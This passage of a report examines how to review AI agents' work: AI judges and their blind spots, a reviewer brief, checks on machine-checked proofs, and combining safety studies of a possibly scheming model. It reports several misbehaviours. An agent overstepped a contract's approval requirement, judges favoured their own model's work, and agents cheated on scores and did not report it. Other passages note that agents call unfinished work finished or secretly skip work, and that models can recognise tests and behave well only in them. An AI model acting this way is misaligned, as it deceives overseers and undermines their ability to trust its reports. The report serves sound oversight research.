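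| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 38% | 77% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95% | 30% | 76% | 28% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 30% | 74% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97% | 22% | 74% | 24% |

For four of the five judges, an approval would raise the reviewer's confidence by at most seven percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra caught far more of the failed runs, but it also rejected so many good ones that a run it rejected would still have an even chance of being right. Fable 5.2 seldom rejected anything, so its rejections are stronger evidence of failure than Astra's, but its approvals are very weak evidence of success.

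From the reasons they gave, the judges seem to have approved failed runs mostly because they missed problems or mistook them for correct behavior, not because they were lenient. Barres and colleagues looked at failed checks that human reviewers had rated fair, in runs that a judge had approved. In 47% of cases the judge never mentioned the problem, and in 39% it described the act that the check forbids and called it right. In the other 14% it named the problem and let it go, as a lenient judge might when breaking a single check fails the whole run. The judges were better at catching runs with many faults. They rejected 82% of the runs that failed four or more checks, but only 32% of those that failed one.

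These judges saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, and they weren't told which model had done the work. Even so, three of the five were more lenient toward their own model. Compared with the other judges, each of the three caught 24 to 33 percentage points fewer of its own model's failed runs than of other models' failed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra and DeepSeek showed no sign of this leniency when they graded with the checks.

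An AI judge can still make errors when it has a good list of checks. Two human reviewers discussed some of the earlier runs and agreed on every check in 150 of them. The AI judge reached the same verdict on 142 of these and passed the other eight, which the reviewers had failed. So eight of the 73 runs it passed (11%) were bad by the reviewers' standard.

The list also has to come from someone who knows what could go wrong. The hospital group already has most of such a list in its grounds for rejection and its list of what the recommendation depends on. An AI reviewer has something definite to look for if it is asked "Do the two groups differ in severity by more than the agreed limit?", whereas "Is the comparison fair?" is as open-ended as the question about the workday.

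### Rejecting correct work

An AI reviewer can also make the opposite error and reject good work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that some reviewers did this more often when they saw a procedural trace, the worker's own account of the steps it took, although a common worry is that a detailed trace makes reviewers gullible.

Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each request set out several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The recommended restaurant either met all of them or failed exactly one, and when it failed, at least one of the reviews shown revealed the failure. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the trace, from none to an eight-step account that included a claim to have double-checked the requirement in question. They also varied whether each review carried the name of the restaurant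 it described. This gave 4,551 usable judgements.

The models caught at least 99% of bad recommendations on average, whatever the trace. But when the reviews had no names, the models rejected 39% of good recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. The effect came mostly from three open-weight models (whose files anyone can download). In the worst case, Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed no clear change.

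Much of the problem was in how the evidence was laid out. When the reviews lacked restaurant names, the model's stated reason for about 60% of false alarms was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that reason and cut Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. Even with names, false alarms still rose with more detailed traces in the three open-weight models. In about half of the remaining cases, the model judged a restaurant wrong because no review confirmed that it met some requirement.

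False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 severity scores are wrong and an AI reviewer catches all 50. With a 39% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 370 correct scores, and only 12% of its flags would be real errors. With a 60% rate, it would flag about 570 correct scores, and only 8% of its flags would be real errors. A nurse would have to sort the real errors from the false alarms, and the reviewer's confidence may not help her. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one, so no confidence threshold would have separated the two.

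These results seem to conflict with Greenblatt's observation that write-ups persuade reviewers, probably because the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues always showed the evidence of the error, and each request listed the requirements, much like the checks in CoworkerBench. Greenblatt's reviewers had to find the fault in a large project, where a misleading description could steer them away from it. The restaurant study doesn't test that situation, and its 19 tasks all come from one kind of work. In both sources, the worker's account changed the verdict without changing the work, which is a good reason to keep that account from the reviewer at first.

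### Deciding which work is better

Some judgements can't be reduced to a list of checks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

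Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as the benchmark about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark 60% of the time, and all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents but scored near chance on this one, so progress on those tests evidently hadn't carried over.

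The task is hard for people too. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals for the same question, before discussion and without filtering for confidence. The benchmark keeps the clearest cases, so the 77% figure overstates how well experts agree in general. Agreement among experts also doesn't prove that a proposal is good. Still, the result is a reason not to let an AI reviewer settle a question on which experts would struggle to agree.

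Two of the models' biases would matter in other reviews. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question behind it, even though their instructions warned against this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but that result comes from only 18 pairs.

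If the hospital group asked an AI reviewer to choose between two comparison groups, the reviewer might similarly favour the one whose description best fitted the request. The hospital group should ask twice, reversing the order of the options, and disregard the answer if it changes. It would be better still to have the AI list objections to each design and let the epidemiologist choose.

### What a second AI reviewer leaves unfound

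Adding another AI reviewer helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. In the CoworkerBench experiment, an agent working as a television station's programming director offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed to it, although the advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, required that agreement first. The agent did this on two of its three workdays, and five AI judges from four companies read each of those workdays three times. The judges approved the agent's work in all 30 readings. In 19 of them, they described the offer and defended it, including one in which Fable 5.2 described the slot as "hers to schedule".

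A simple calculation shows how much shared blind spots can cost. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share p of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that both miss exactly the same errors. The share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two AI systems each miss 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, both systems miss the same 9% of the errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.216, or about 22%.

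The 0.6 comes from Shi and colleagues, who found that correlation between the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash when both models answered the same questions. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41. Applying these figures to review is only an illustration, because answering a question wrongly is different from overlooking an error in someone else's work.

| Second reviewer | Correlation with the first | Errors missed by both, out of 100 |
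|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 9 |
| A person, if the first is a model | 0.41 | 18 |
| Another model | 0.60 | 22 |
| One with identical blind spots | 1 | 30 |

The first reviewer misses 30 errors. A second reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first's would find 21 of them, but the second model finds only about eight, and a person who is no more accurate overall finds about 12. This is a reason to have a person do the second review even when people are no more accurate than the AI.

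Adding more models may catch almost no further errors. For example, their misses could have a correlation of 0.6 if every model missed the same 20% or so of the errors and each independently missed 12% of the rest. Two reviewers would then leave 22% of the errors undetected, three would leave 21%, and no number of reviewers could leave less than 20%. If all the misses were independent, three reviewers would leave less than 3%. Unanimous approval from a large panel of models can therefore be very weak evidence that the work is correct if the models share a wrong idea of what the task requires, as the judges did with the advertiser.

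Using a different company's model as the reviewer is still sensible, because some models were lenient towards their own work. But the 0.6 figure was for models from two different companies, so switching companies doesn't make a reviewer independent. A written check can help more, because it supplies knowledge that the models failed to apply on their own.

### A brief for an AI reviewer

The hospital group could give an AI reviewer this brief for the comparison group.

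> You are checking one part of an analysis by another system. The work may be right or wrong. You have the original records, the group's instructions, the code and a list of the commands that ran. You do not have the report.
>
> Answer each question "yes", "no" or "cannot tell":
>
> 1. Do all patients in both groups have at least 30 days of records after discharge?
> 2. Is the difference in severity between the groups within the agreed limit?
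> 3. Did the exclusion rule remove similar shares of the two groups, within the agreed limit?
> 4. Did the code match patients on every characteristic named in the instructions?
> 5. Does the agent's list of abandoned attempts include every comparison that the commands show it ran?
>
> For each answer, give the record numbers or lines of code that support it, and any calculation you used. Answer "no" only if you can point to the fault. If the evidence is missing, answer "cannot tell" and say what would settle the question.
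>
> List anything else that could make the programme look better or worse than it is.

Someone in the group should start this review in a new session. The hospital agent may soften the instructions if it launches the reviewer itself, and a reviewer that continues the agent's session will have read all the agent's explanations. The group should also remove code comments from the reviewer's copy, because they can contain the same claims as the report, and leave out the agent's written reasoning. A second reviewer can search that reasoning separately, since the agent sometimes mentions a shortcut there.

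The questions name particular failures because the judges in CoworkerBench missed so much without a list. The open request comes last because no list is complete. The answers to it will probably include more false alarms, so a person should treat them as suggestions for further checks. The reviewer can answer "cannot tell" instead of rejecting whatever it can't confirm. Every record and table should have a label identifying the patient or group it describes, since models in the restaurant study often rejected good work when they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about.

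Software can do the first check on the evidence. In CoworkerBench, the judge must quote evidence for each verdict, and a program checks that every quotation exists. The hospital group can do the same with record numbers and lines of code. A real quotation may still not support the verdict, so a person should read the evidence behind any answer that could change the decision.

Before relying on the reviewer, the group should test it on copies of earlier work whose faults are known. It could prepare 20 copies with one seeded error each, including some errors that the five questions don't mention, and 20 copies without errors. Suppose the reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects two of the 20 sound copies. Its catch rate is about 70% (95% interval 46% to 88%), and its false alarm rate is about 10% (1% to 32%). Those intervals are wide, but the group could still use the test to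 identify a reviewer that approves nearly everything or rejects most good work. The group should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the brief.

Testing a second AI reviewer on the same 20 errors can show whether it is worth having. If two models each miss six errors and five of them are the same, the second model catches only one error that the first missed. A person who also misses six, but only two of the same ones as the first model, would catch four.

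## The procedure applied to a machine-checked proof and to a safety assessment

Software can check some parts of the hospital analysis, but nobody can confirm others, so it falls between a machine-checked proof and a safety assessment in how fully it can be checked. A program checks every step of the proof, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the proof establishes the right theorem. In an assessment of whether a new AI model is safe to deploy, the most important steps require judgement, and a mistake may be discovered only after it has done harm.

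### What the software leaves to the reviewer

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. If the kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

AI-written proofs can be too long to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes a Lean proof that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take about 450 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day.

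The kernel checks the proof, so the reviewer doesn't need to read it. But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted, so the reviewer still has to check the statement, the definitions it uses and any unproved assumptions the proof relies on.

Checking what the proof assumes is quick. An agent that can't prove a step might leave a placeholder called "sorry", or add an axiom that asserts the step. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also reveals placeholders. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, reports no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms.

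Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. This is a strong test because Mathlib's version came from outside the project. The statement also needs few definitions, since it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers.

The proof itself defines many more advanced objects. If one of those definitions were wrong, some intermediate results would be about the wrong object, but the theorem would still follow from the axioms. The mistake would matter to anyone who reused the definition elsewhere. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who started a community effort to formalise the same theorem, reviewed the proof and said that AI-written work of this kind is now robust enough to build on.

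*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem. A second proof adds little assurance about the theorem, because the kernel had already checked the first, and any mistake in the formal statement would affect both proofs. Rerunning the kernel on a computer that the agents could not reach would be more useful.

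Some statements take much more work to check. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of the others. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, so a reviewer has to check the definition of every family and every exception.

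If one definition were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept its proof. One test is to ask for a Lean proof that the rotation group of a cube, which is not simple, is not on the list. No such proof would exist under the loose definition.

Axiom's agents wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the kernel checked every logical step. The work also exposed errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the Lean proof takes a different route. Axiom consulted several expert group theorists about the list of errors. The list shows experts where the old argument failed, but not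 whether the new definitions are right.

### Theorems that are too easy to prove

The kernel gives more protection against mistakes that make a statement false than against mistakes that make it too weak. If someone let a be zero in Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and the agents would fail to prove it. But if someone required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify and the proof would be trivial. The reviewer should therefore look mainly for mistakes that weaken the statement.

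Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, developed checks for this while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by the US standards agency NIST, into Lean. First, an AI judge compares each Lean statement with the original. Then another model translates the Lean back into English without seeing the code comments, and a judge compares that translation with the original too.

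The second check is numerical. If a formula equates two expressions, a program calculates both at sample points and compares the results.

The last check is for empty theorems. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other and therefore imply anything.

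This happened with a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral. The original lists them by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version lists them by their horizontal position. No such list can exist, because there is always another zero further to the left, so the assumptions were contradictory. The proof compiled and every AI judge in the comparison accepted the statement as faithful, so only the check for empty theorems caught the error.

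Mei and Douglas tested the combined checks on 471 statements from their project, 289 of them wrong, including some they had altered on purpose. Of the statements that passed, 4.8% were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 alone and 31.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The combined checks also flagged 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Ordinary work would probably contain fewer errors, so the next table applies the same catch rates and false alarm rates to 1,000 statements, 100 of which are wrong.

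| Check | Wrong statements that pass | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 2 | 406 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 10 | 158 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 25 | 109 |

Compared with GPT-5.5 alone, the combined checks would stop eight more errors and raise about 250 more false alarms. That seems worthwhile for a library that other proofs will build on, but perhaps not for a single exercise. The developers refined the checks on this project, so the result may be too favorable. On two outside collections, 4.4% and 14.8% of the statements that passed GPT-5.5 alone were wrong, compared with 1.9% and 9.2% of those that passed the combined checks.

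The numerical check also found errors in the originals. In one outside collection, it flagged 41 statements that the collection labelled correct, and expert review found real defects in all 41. One faithfully translated a false claim about how closely a formula approximates any function of a certain kind. The program found that the claim fails for the exponential function. Comparing the Lean with the original would not reveal this kind of error, because the two match.

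But the numerical check can miss a statement that covers too few cases. If a formula should hold for all numbers and the Lean version covers only positive ones, every sample point will agree. Mei and Douglas call this a common failure.

People also review the work at three stages. After the agents extract the formulas, each formula must appear in Lean or in a file explaining why it doesn't. Each statement must then pass the checks or go on a list for human review, and each proof must be complete or go on a list of unproved statements. AI auditors fix simple problems on these lists and leave the hard ones to experts. Every altered statement goes through the checks again. Only a person can approve a statement that fails the checks, for example because the original contains a misprint. Mei and Douglas say agents working alone may get stuck or secretly skip work.

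The project has complete proofs of 1,142 statements but has verified only 641 as faithful, so at least 501 have a proof but no such verification. Someone who saw only that a theorem was "proved in Lean" would not know whether its statement had been verified as faithful.

### Defective specifications that pass

A machine-checked proof can also show that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. If the specification requires too little, a bad program can pass.

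Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested whether an AI auditor could find such faults. They used K, a different proof system, on 12 small programming tasks. For each task they prepared two packages, one sound and one deliberately defective, each containing a program, a specification and a proof. All 24 passed the proof checker.

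In three of the defective packages, the specification required too little. Three others relied on an unjustified shortcut, three proved something about a program that differed from the one delivered, and three misdescribed how the programming language works. In one case, a shortcut skipped the faulty code and supplied the answer that the specification required.

GPT-5.6 Sol audited each package in a new session, without access to the other package in the pair, earlier reviews or the worker's account. It found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages. The audits of the other two defective packages produced no report because the service was overloaded, but both found the defect when the researchers reran them. Even finding all 12 defects is compatible with a true catch rate of about 76%. The defects were also artificial, and the packages were simple enough for an expert to review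 each pair in about five minutes.

Agents also write weak specifications without anyone planting them. In another experiment, Zhai and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna 31 short programs in a language where familiar symbols had swapped meanings, so that a minus sign meant addition. In 31 of 124 attempts without the researchers' guidance, the specification left out inputs it should have covered. In some attempts, the model restricted the input so that the program's loop never ran.

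The researchers caught these by listing particular inputs that any adequate specification must cover. A reviewer can do the same with a Lean theorem by choosing a few cases it should apply to, including awkward ones, and checking that each satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

For a Lean proof, the list of axioms ranks first by value per hour, since reading it takes minutes and one bad axiom could make the whole proof worthless. The statement and definitions need most of the reviewer's time.

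| Order | Part | Test | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Axioms and gaps | Have Lean list them | Whether the standard axioms are consistent |
| 2 | Statement | Compare it with a version from outside the project; try cases it must cover; look for contradictory assumptions | Missing cases that nobody thought to try |
| 3 | Definitions in the statement | Try examples that should and should not satisfy them | Unusual objects that nobody tried |
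| 4 | Reasoning | Rerun the kernel on a separate computer | Faults in the kernel |

### Combining studies of a new model

Now suppose that an AI company has trained a new model and asks existing AI agents to study whether it is safe to deploy. The agents design tests, run them and write up the results. Someone then combines the results into one estimate of the risk, which Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment. They focus on the risk that the new model is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

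Nobody can safely test what matters most, which is how the model would behave if it were in a position to cause serious harm. The company has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and experiments on other models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much can be learned from these about the new model, which is a fuzzy task with no answer to check against.

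The agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The company might then deploy the model because of a mistaken assessment and discover the error only when the model does harm.

Even if each study is sound, someone can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. Studies can also share methods, the agents that ran them may have learned from the same data, and their reviewers may have the same biases.

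To see how much this matters, suppose 200 of 1,000 new models are unsafe. Safe models pass every study. Each study assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, but 40 of the unsafe models recognise tests and behave well in all of them. The other 160 each have a one-in-four chance of passing any given study.

One study lets through 80 unsafe models: the 40 that recognise tests and a quarter of the other 160. Five such studies together still let through those 40, but almost none of the others. Suppose instead that the five studies rested on separate assumptions, each of which fails independently for one unsafe model in five. Each study alone would still let through 80 unsafe models, but the five together would let through only about two.

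| Studies passed | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 | 20% |
| One | 80 | 9.1% |
| Two with separate assumptions | 32 | 3.8% |
| Five with separate assumptions | 2 | 0.3% |
| Five sharing one assumption | 40 | 4.8% |
| One hundred sharing one assumption | 40 | 4.8% |
| Five sharing one assumption, plus one with its own | 16 | 2.0% |

On these figures, five studies that share an assumption reduce the risk less than two that don't. Adding 95 more of the same kind would lower the remaining risk by almost nothing, while adding one with a separate assumption would cut it by more than half. Showing that only one unsafe model in 20 recognises tests would help even more, reducing the risk after the original five studies to about 1.3%.

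The reviewer should therefore begin with the assumptions that several studies share. One way to find them is to list what would make each study's result misleading and look for answers that recur. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from existing work on safety cases. These are diagrams of which results depend on which assumptions, with probabilities attached. The calculation above is a very small example.

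Such a diagram can't include a dependence that nobody has noticed, and the dependences can change. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible could fail at once. Relying on a few key studies would simplify the diagram, but the result would depend on the judgement of whoever chose them. An AI system is a doubtful choice for that job, because most models performed close to chance in *TASTE*.

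### What experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks much of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, resembles experimental science. Biologists and physicists often disagree about how to interpret a result, but they can usually run another experiment. Philosophers and forecasters have to judge arguments without experiments, and their disagreements last much longer.

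Alignment researchers can run experiments unusually easily because they have access to a model's behaviour and internals, and many tests need little computing power. Carlsmith expects AI agents to do much of this work, some of which could improve review. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them unaided, and measure whether AI help lets them catch more.

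They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones whose answers they can still check. Good results would be some evidence that the model also does well on problems too hard to check, although that would still be an extrapolation.

Carlsmith accepts that combining the results into a safety assessment partly requires judgement. He notes that a company can repeat a failed training run, but may not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems to help with the harder judgements without first making major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Bowkis and colleagues think the main methods for training agents to make such judgements have unsolved problems.

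Recent evidence supports Carlsmith on the measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery of users, in small open models. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods and tried to improve several test scores at once.

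The researchers took several of the precautions that a reviewer of delegated work would want. They never showed the agents the test questions, and they hid one further test entirely. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its results and could not change the description afterwards. An AI monitor compared the description with the code and rejected methods that used forbidden data.

For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and usually helped in longer conversations where another AI system invented new situations to provoke the bad behaviour.

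A later check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a lucky score. The researchers reported none of the 39. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, monitored the code and confirmed the cheating, so the count could leave out tricks that this model doesn't recognise as cheating.

One of the tests was also weak. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the test had so few questions that a score had to fall by about 11 to 13 percentage points to count. All ten chosen methods passed, although scores for following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test could rule out a collapse but could not show that the models were as capable as before.

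In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The data was designed to raise scores on that kind of audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence about how the model behaves in other settings.

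Chen and colleagues chose these problems because they were measurable, and they say the results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Agents can supply better evidence for a safety assessment, but someone still has to decide what low scores on ten known problems imply about rare or unknown ones.

For the company's five studies, the review could run in this order.

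| Order | Part | Test | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumption that all five studies share | Train a model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, and see whether the studies catch it | Whether a model that learned this by itself would look the same; shared assumptions that nobody noticed |
| 2 | Relevance of the tests to real use | Predict the model's behaviour in a new setting, then test the prediction | Situations too rare or dangerous to try |
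| 3 | Individual results | Use hidden test questions, and read the code and logs | Errors that the agents and reviewers both miss |
| 4 | Combined estimate | Recalculate it with each shared assumption false | Whether the starting probabilities are reasonable |

The last test can change the estimate a lot. If every unsafe model could recognise tests, all 200 would pass all five studies, and the chance that a passing model is unsafe would be 20%, the same as before the studies.

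## Deciding whether to accept, restrict, redo or reject

Once the review hours run out, the hospital group must accept the analysis and expand the programme, restrict its use to a smaller decision, have part of it redone, or reject it. The choice depends mainly on the remaining expected loss, which is the chance of an undiscovered error in each part times the harm it would do, summed over all parts. According to the estimates used to rank the checks, the 12-hour review reduces this loss from about 230 units to about 93.

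| Part | Expected loss before review | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 125 | 62.5 |
| Exclusion rule | 60 | 12 |
| Code arithmetic | 10 | 10 |
| Prose against tables | 5 | 5 |
| Definition of readmission | 30 | 3 |
| Citations | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 230 | 93 |

The 93 is an average over everything the review might find, assuming the group fixes any error that turns up. If the review finds nothing, the remaining loss is about 103. When a check that catches half of bad comparison groups finds no problem, the chance of a bad one falls only from 25% to 14%.

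### What to do about the comparison group

Two-thirds of the remaining loss comes from the comparison group, and another 13 hours of proofreading the prose, code and citations would not reduce it. Reducing it requires new evidence about the comparison, either from a second analysis using a different method or from a limited trial of the programme.

Suppose a unit is $1,000 and an hour of review costs $100. Suppose also that a second analysis would cost 10 units and expose 60% of the bad comparison groups that the review missed, and that a trial would cost 30 units and expose 90% of them.

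| Choice | Extra cost | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand now | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| Proofread the other parts, then expand | 1 | 83 | 84 |
| Commission a second analysis | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Run a limited trial | 30 | 36 | 66 |

The last two are practically tied, so the choice depends on whether the second analysis would be independent. An analyst who matched patients from the same records would miss the same unrecorded differences, such as who has family at home. If that analysis exposed only 20% of the bad groups, its total would be 90, hardly better than expanding now. Since wards joined the programme on different dates, a better design might compare each ward before and after it joined. That could also go wrong, but for different reasons.

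The trial would assign patients at random, with about 2,000 in each group. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 15% to 12%. The 30 units have to cover the running costs, the delay and the one-in-five chance of missing a real benefit of that size.

The group should reject the analysis if it meets an agreed ground for rejection and nobody can repair it, or if even the cheapest option costs more than the decision is worth. If the group expected only 50 units of benefit from the programme, none of the four choices would be worthwhile.

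### Whether delegating was worth it

Delegation is worthwhile if the cost of the AI, the cost of review and the remaining expected loss total less than the corresponding total for doing the work oneself. People often leave the remaining loss out of this comparison, or assume that their own work has none. The next table compares the agent with a staff analyst who would need 200 hours.

| | AI agent | Analyst, as error-prone as the agent | Analyst with a 15% chance of a bad comparison group |
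|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remaining expected loss | 93 | 93 | 68 |
| Total | 95 | 114 | 89 |

Delegation saves about 19 units if the analyst is no better than the agent at choosing a comparison group. It loses about 6 units if the analyst would choose a bad group 15% of the time, compared with the agent's 25%. Delegation breaks even when the analyst's rate is about 17%, so a modest advantage in the analyst's judgement outweighs 200 hours of work.

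For routine work, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same comparison to calculate a break-even time for dealing with an error, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If AI saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Those given GPT-4 and some advice on using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but 60% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. The AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with.

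The person who delegates may not bear all of these consequences. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a formal model to show how a worker can sensibly skip checks that the employer would want, because the worker does the checking and the employer suffers most of the loss. In one example, the AI is right 65% of the time, and the worker is right 75% of the time and redoes any task where they detect an AI error. By the paper's formula, the worker has to catch about 38% of the AI's errors before delegated work is right as often as the worker's own. The hospital group should therefore count the effort and losses across the whole organisation, including losses to patients.

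### How much time checking takes

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, describes the "verification burden" as the time and mental effort people spend deciding whether AI output is accurate and appropriate (*Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, November 2026, an essay republished by the Kansas Press Association). She argues that people usually know when something they are making is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Finding an error starts another round of correction and checking, and she cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it took more work. She also cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies, which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read.

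Her main evidence on time is METR's randomised trial from early 2025, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them faster. The trial compared tasks done with and without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the extra time developers spent checking. It is also out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 and estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR calls this very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the true reduction was probably larger.

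People can save time overall and still find checking hard. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said coding agents reduced their workload. But 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 41% said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double the number of code changes per developer. The company had nearly done so after ten months, but the number of changes per reviewer also doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is some reassurance that quality held up, though these measures include only problems that somebody noticed.

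The best case that checking can be quick comes from Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*. At the newspaper Bergens Tidende, AI writes short versions of finished stories. An editor there estimates that the reporter who wrote the story can check the short version in a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing it by hand takes three to five minutes. A second check by an editor adds a minute or two. These are one person's estimates, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre. Trattner contrasts the estimates with a survey of office workers in which nearly 40% of the time saved by AI went on rework, which would still leave most of the saving.

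Trattner's explanation is that checking takes little effort for whoever did the original work. Feigh would probably agree, and she says the studies don't establish a universal verification "tax". Nobody at the hospital group did the agent's analysis, so the effort of checking it will probably be closer to the office workers' than to the reporter's. The group could save time by having the epidemiologist who designed the comparison review the analysis, but the review would be less independent.

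### Releasing repeated work without a full review

The calculation changes if the agent does the same kind of task many times. Suppose the hospital group wants it to score patients' severity from the nurses' notes every week. In the method that Cho and Sun tested on financial questions, a second model scores each answer, and only answers with a high enough score go out without a person checking them. The group would set the rule for release as follows:

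1. Before a pilot, it lists candidate rules. Each combines a minimum score with a maximum number of attempts, because the first model can revise an answer that scores too low.
2. In the pilot, each task gets one of the minimum scores at random, and an expert grades the first answer that reaches it.
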